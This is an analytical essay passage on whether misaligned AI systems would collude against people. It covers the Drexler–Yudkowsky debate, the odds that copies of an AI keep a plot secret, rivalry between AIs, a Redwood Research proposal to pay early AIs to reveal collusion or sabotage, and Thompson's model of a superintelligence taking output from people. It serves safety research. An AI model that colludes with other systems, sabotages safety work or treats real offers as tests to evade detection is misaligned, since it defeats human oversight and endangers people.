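Suppose 20 AI systems all have to stay silent for a plot to succeed, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The plot has about a 12% chance of staying secret. But if all 20 are copies that always make the same choice, that chance is 90%. Adding systems therefore makes a plot more likely to be reported only if they differ in ways that affect whether they would report it.

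Drexler argues that companies would want this variety anyway, because independent critics catch more mistakes. But companies also have reasons to use the same few models everywhere, and to build agents that remember earlier work and carry out long tasks. Both practices make his conditions harder to meet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, told Drexler that it would be arrogant to expect 20 entities far more intelligent than humans to betray one another if they could all do better by cooperating. They might find a strategy that no person had thought of. They could also predict one another well enough to cooperate only with those likely to cooperate in return, while people would understand them too poorly to join the agreement.

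Drexler replied that rejecting a promising approach required something closer to a proof than general claims about intelligent entities. He argued that a system can be superhumanly good at a task without having plans of its own. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what people could do with them before someone built stronger ones. Drexler answered that people could use them to design and test defences that would limit what stronger systems could do.

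Drexler and Yudkowsky were partly discussing different kinds of AI system. Drexler's case is stronger for systems that answer separate questions and keep no memory, and Yudkowsky's is stronger for agents that pursue long-term aims and understand one another well. Some researchers take a middle position. They think careful design could prevent collusion in a large and varied group of systems, but expect that two superintelligent systems set to argue against each other would collude.

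### Allies or rivals?

Misaligned AIs may want very different things from one another, which might lead them to compete instead of joining forces. One counterargument compares them to rival colonial powers. Two invading countries can hate each other and still make a deal at the expense of a local leader who hopes to play them off against each other, because their diplomats meet each other more often than they meet him and understand each other better.

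Critics reply that colonial powers often fought one another, with local peoples on both sides. An AI that shared some human aims might likewise join people against the rest. Others answer that fighting among colonizers seldom left the colonized better off. The history seems to partly support both sides. Rivalry didn't stop powerful countries from dividing up weaker ones, but it sometimes gave local leaders room to bargain.

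AIs with different aims can still both gain from working together. Two AIs that each want the whole world might both prefer an even chance of winning it to leaving people in charge. But once people are no longer a threat, the stronger AI has reason to take everything, and the weaker one should foresee this. Mexican traffickers faced the same problem when an arrest left one faction much stronger than its neighbour. AIs could avoid it if they were able to divide power in a way that neither could later undo, or to merge their aims.

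### Would one AI inform on the others?

People could try to break up a plot by paying one of the AIs to reveal it. Suppose an AI thinks the plot has a chance p of giving it everything it wants, and that there is a chance t that people will keep their promise. It should inform if they offer it more than

p / t

of what it wants. If p is 1% and t is 50%, an offer of just over 2% is enough. If p is 40%, people would have to offer more than 80%. An AI that wants only a limited amount might accept much less.

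This is why Redwood Research focuses on early misaligned AIs, which have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developer to replace it with a more capable model that may not share its aims. People could pay it to demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and reveal any plans to collude with other AIs.

AIs can't own property or sue, so Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent their interests. Developers would donate money to the foundation on an AI's behalf. The AI could spend some of it once people had partly checked that it had kept its side of the deal, and the foundation would hold most of the rest until people had better tools for judging the AI's conduct. The AI would have to rely more on the trustees than on the developer, much as darknet buyers rely on escrow instead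 of trusting each seller.

People have some advantages over conspirators in making such offers. They can negotiate openly, and they have laws and institutions they want to keep, while a conspirator asks its partners to trust it as it betrays someone else. But one company can't bind its government or future generations. It may also struggle to tell which of two AIs is telling the truth when each accuses the other. Italian courts had similar trouble judging an informant when they believed Vincenzo Scarantino's false confession.

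An AI also has more reason than a mafioso to doubt that an offer is real. Buscetta could see that he was talking to a real judge. A developer can invent an entire situation or train a model to believe something false, so an AI may suspect that an offer is only another test. The more often developers use fake offers to look for misaligned AIs, the harder it is to make a real offer believable. Small payments that an AI can check immediately and a public record of kept promises might help.

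### If a plot succeeded

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025), who has also studied the American Mafia's hearings, considers a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and that they can no longer restrain. He argues that even this AI might not take everything from them, because people who lose everything produce less.

Suppose taking everything gives it 10 this year and 2 in every later year, while taking a moderate share gives it 6 every year. It does better with the moderate share if its discount factor is at least

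(10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5.

Thompson expects that an AI that can be backed up and has no natural lifespan would be patient enough to meet this condition. If people could move to a rival AI's territory, the first AI would have another reason to limit what it took. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might choose to pay in advance if people produced no more than they needed to live. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

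The model depends on people producing something the AI wants and couldn't get with fewer resources some other way. Thompson argues that people would still be useful for simple work, because the AI would have better uses for its own computing power. But the land and energy that keep people alive might be worth more to the AI than anything they could make, and then it would have little reason to leave them those resources.

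Patience could also harm people. It gives a single AI reason to leave people some of their output, but it would also make self-enforcing agreements between AIs easier to sustain, because each AI would give more weight to future payoffs. If patient rivals agreed not to compete for people's output, people would have no better alternative.
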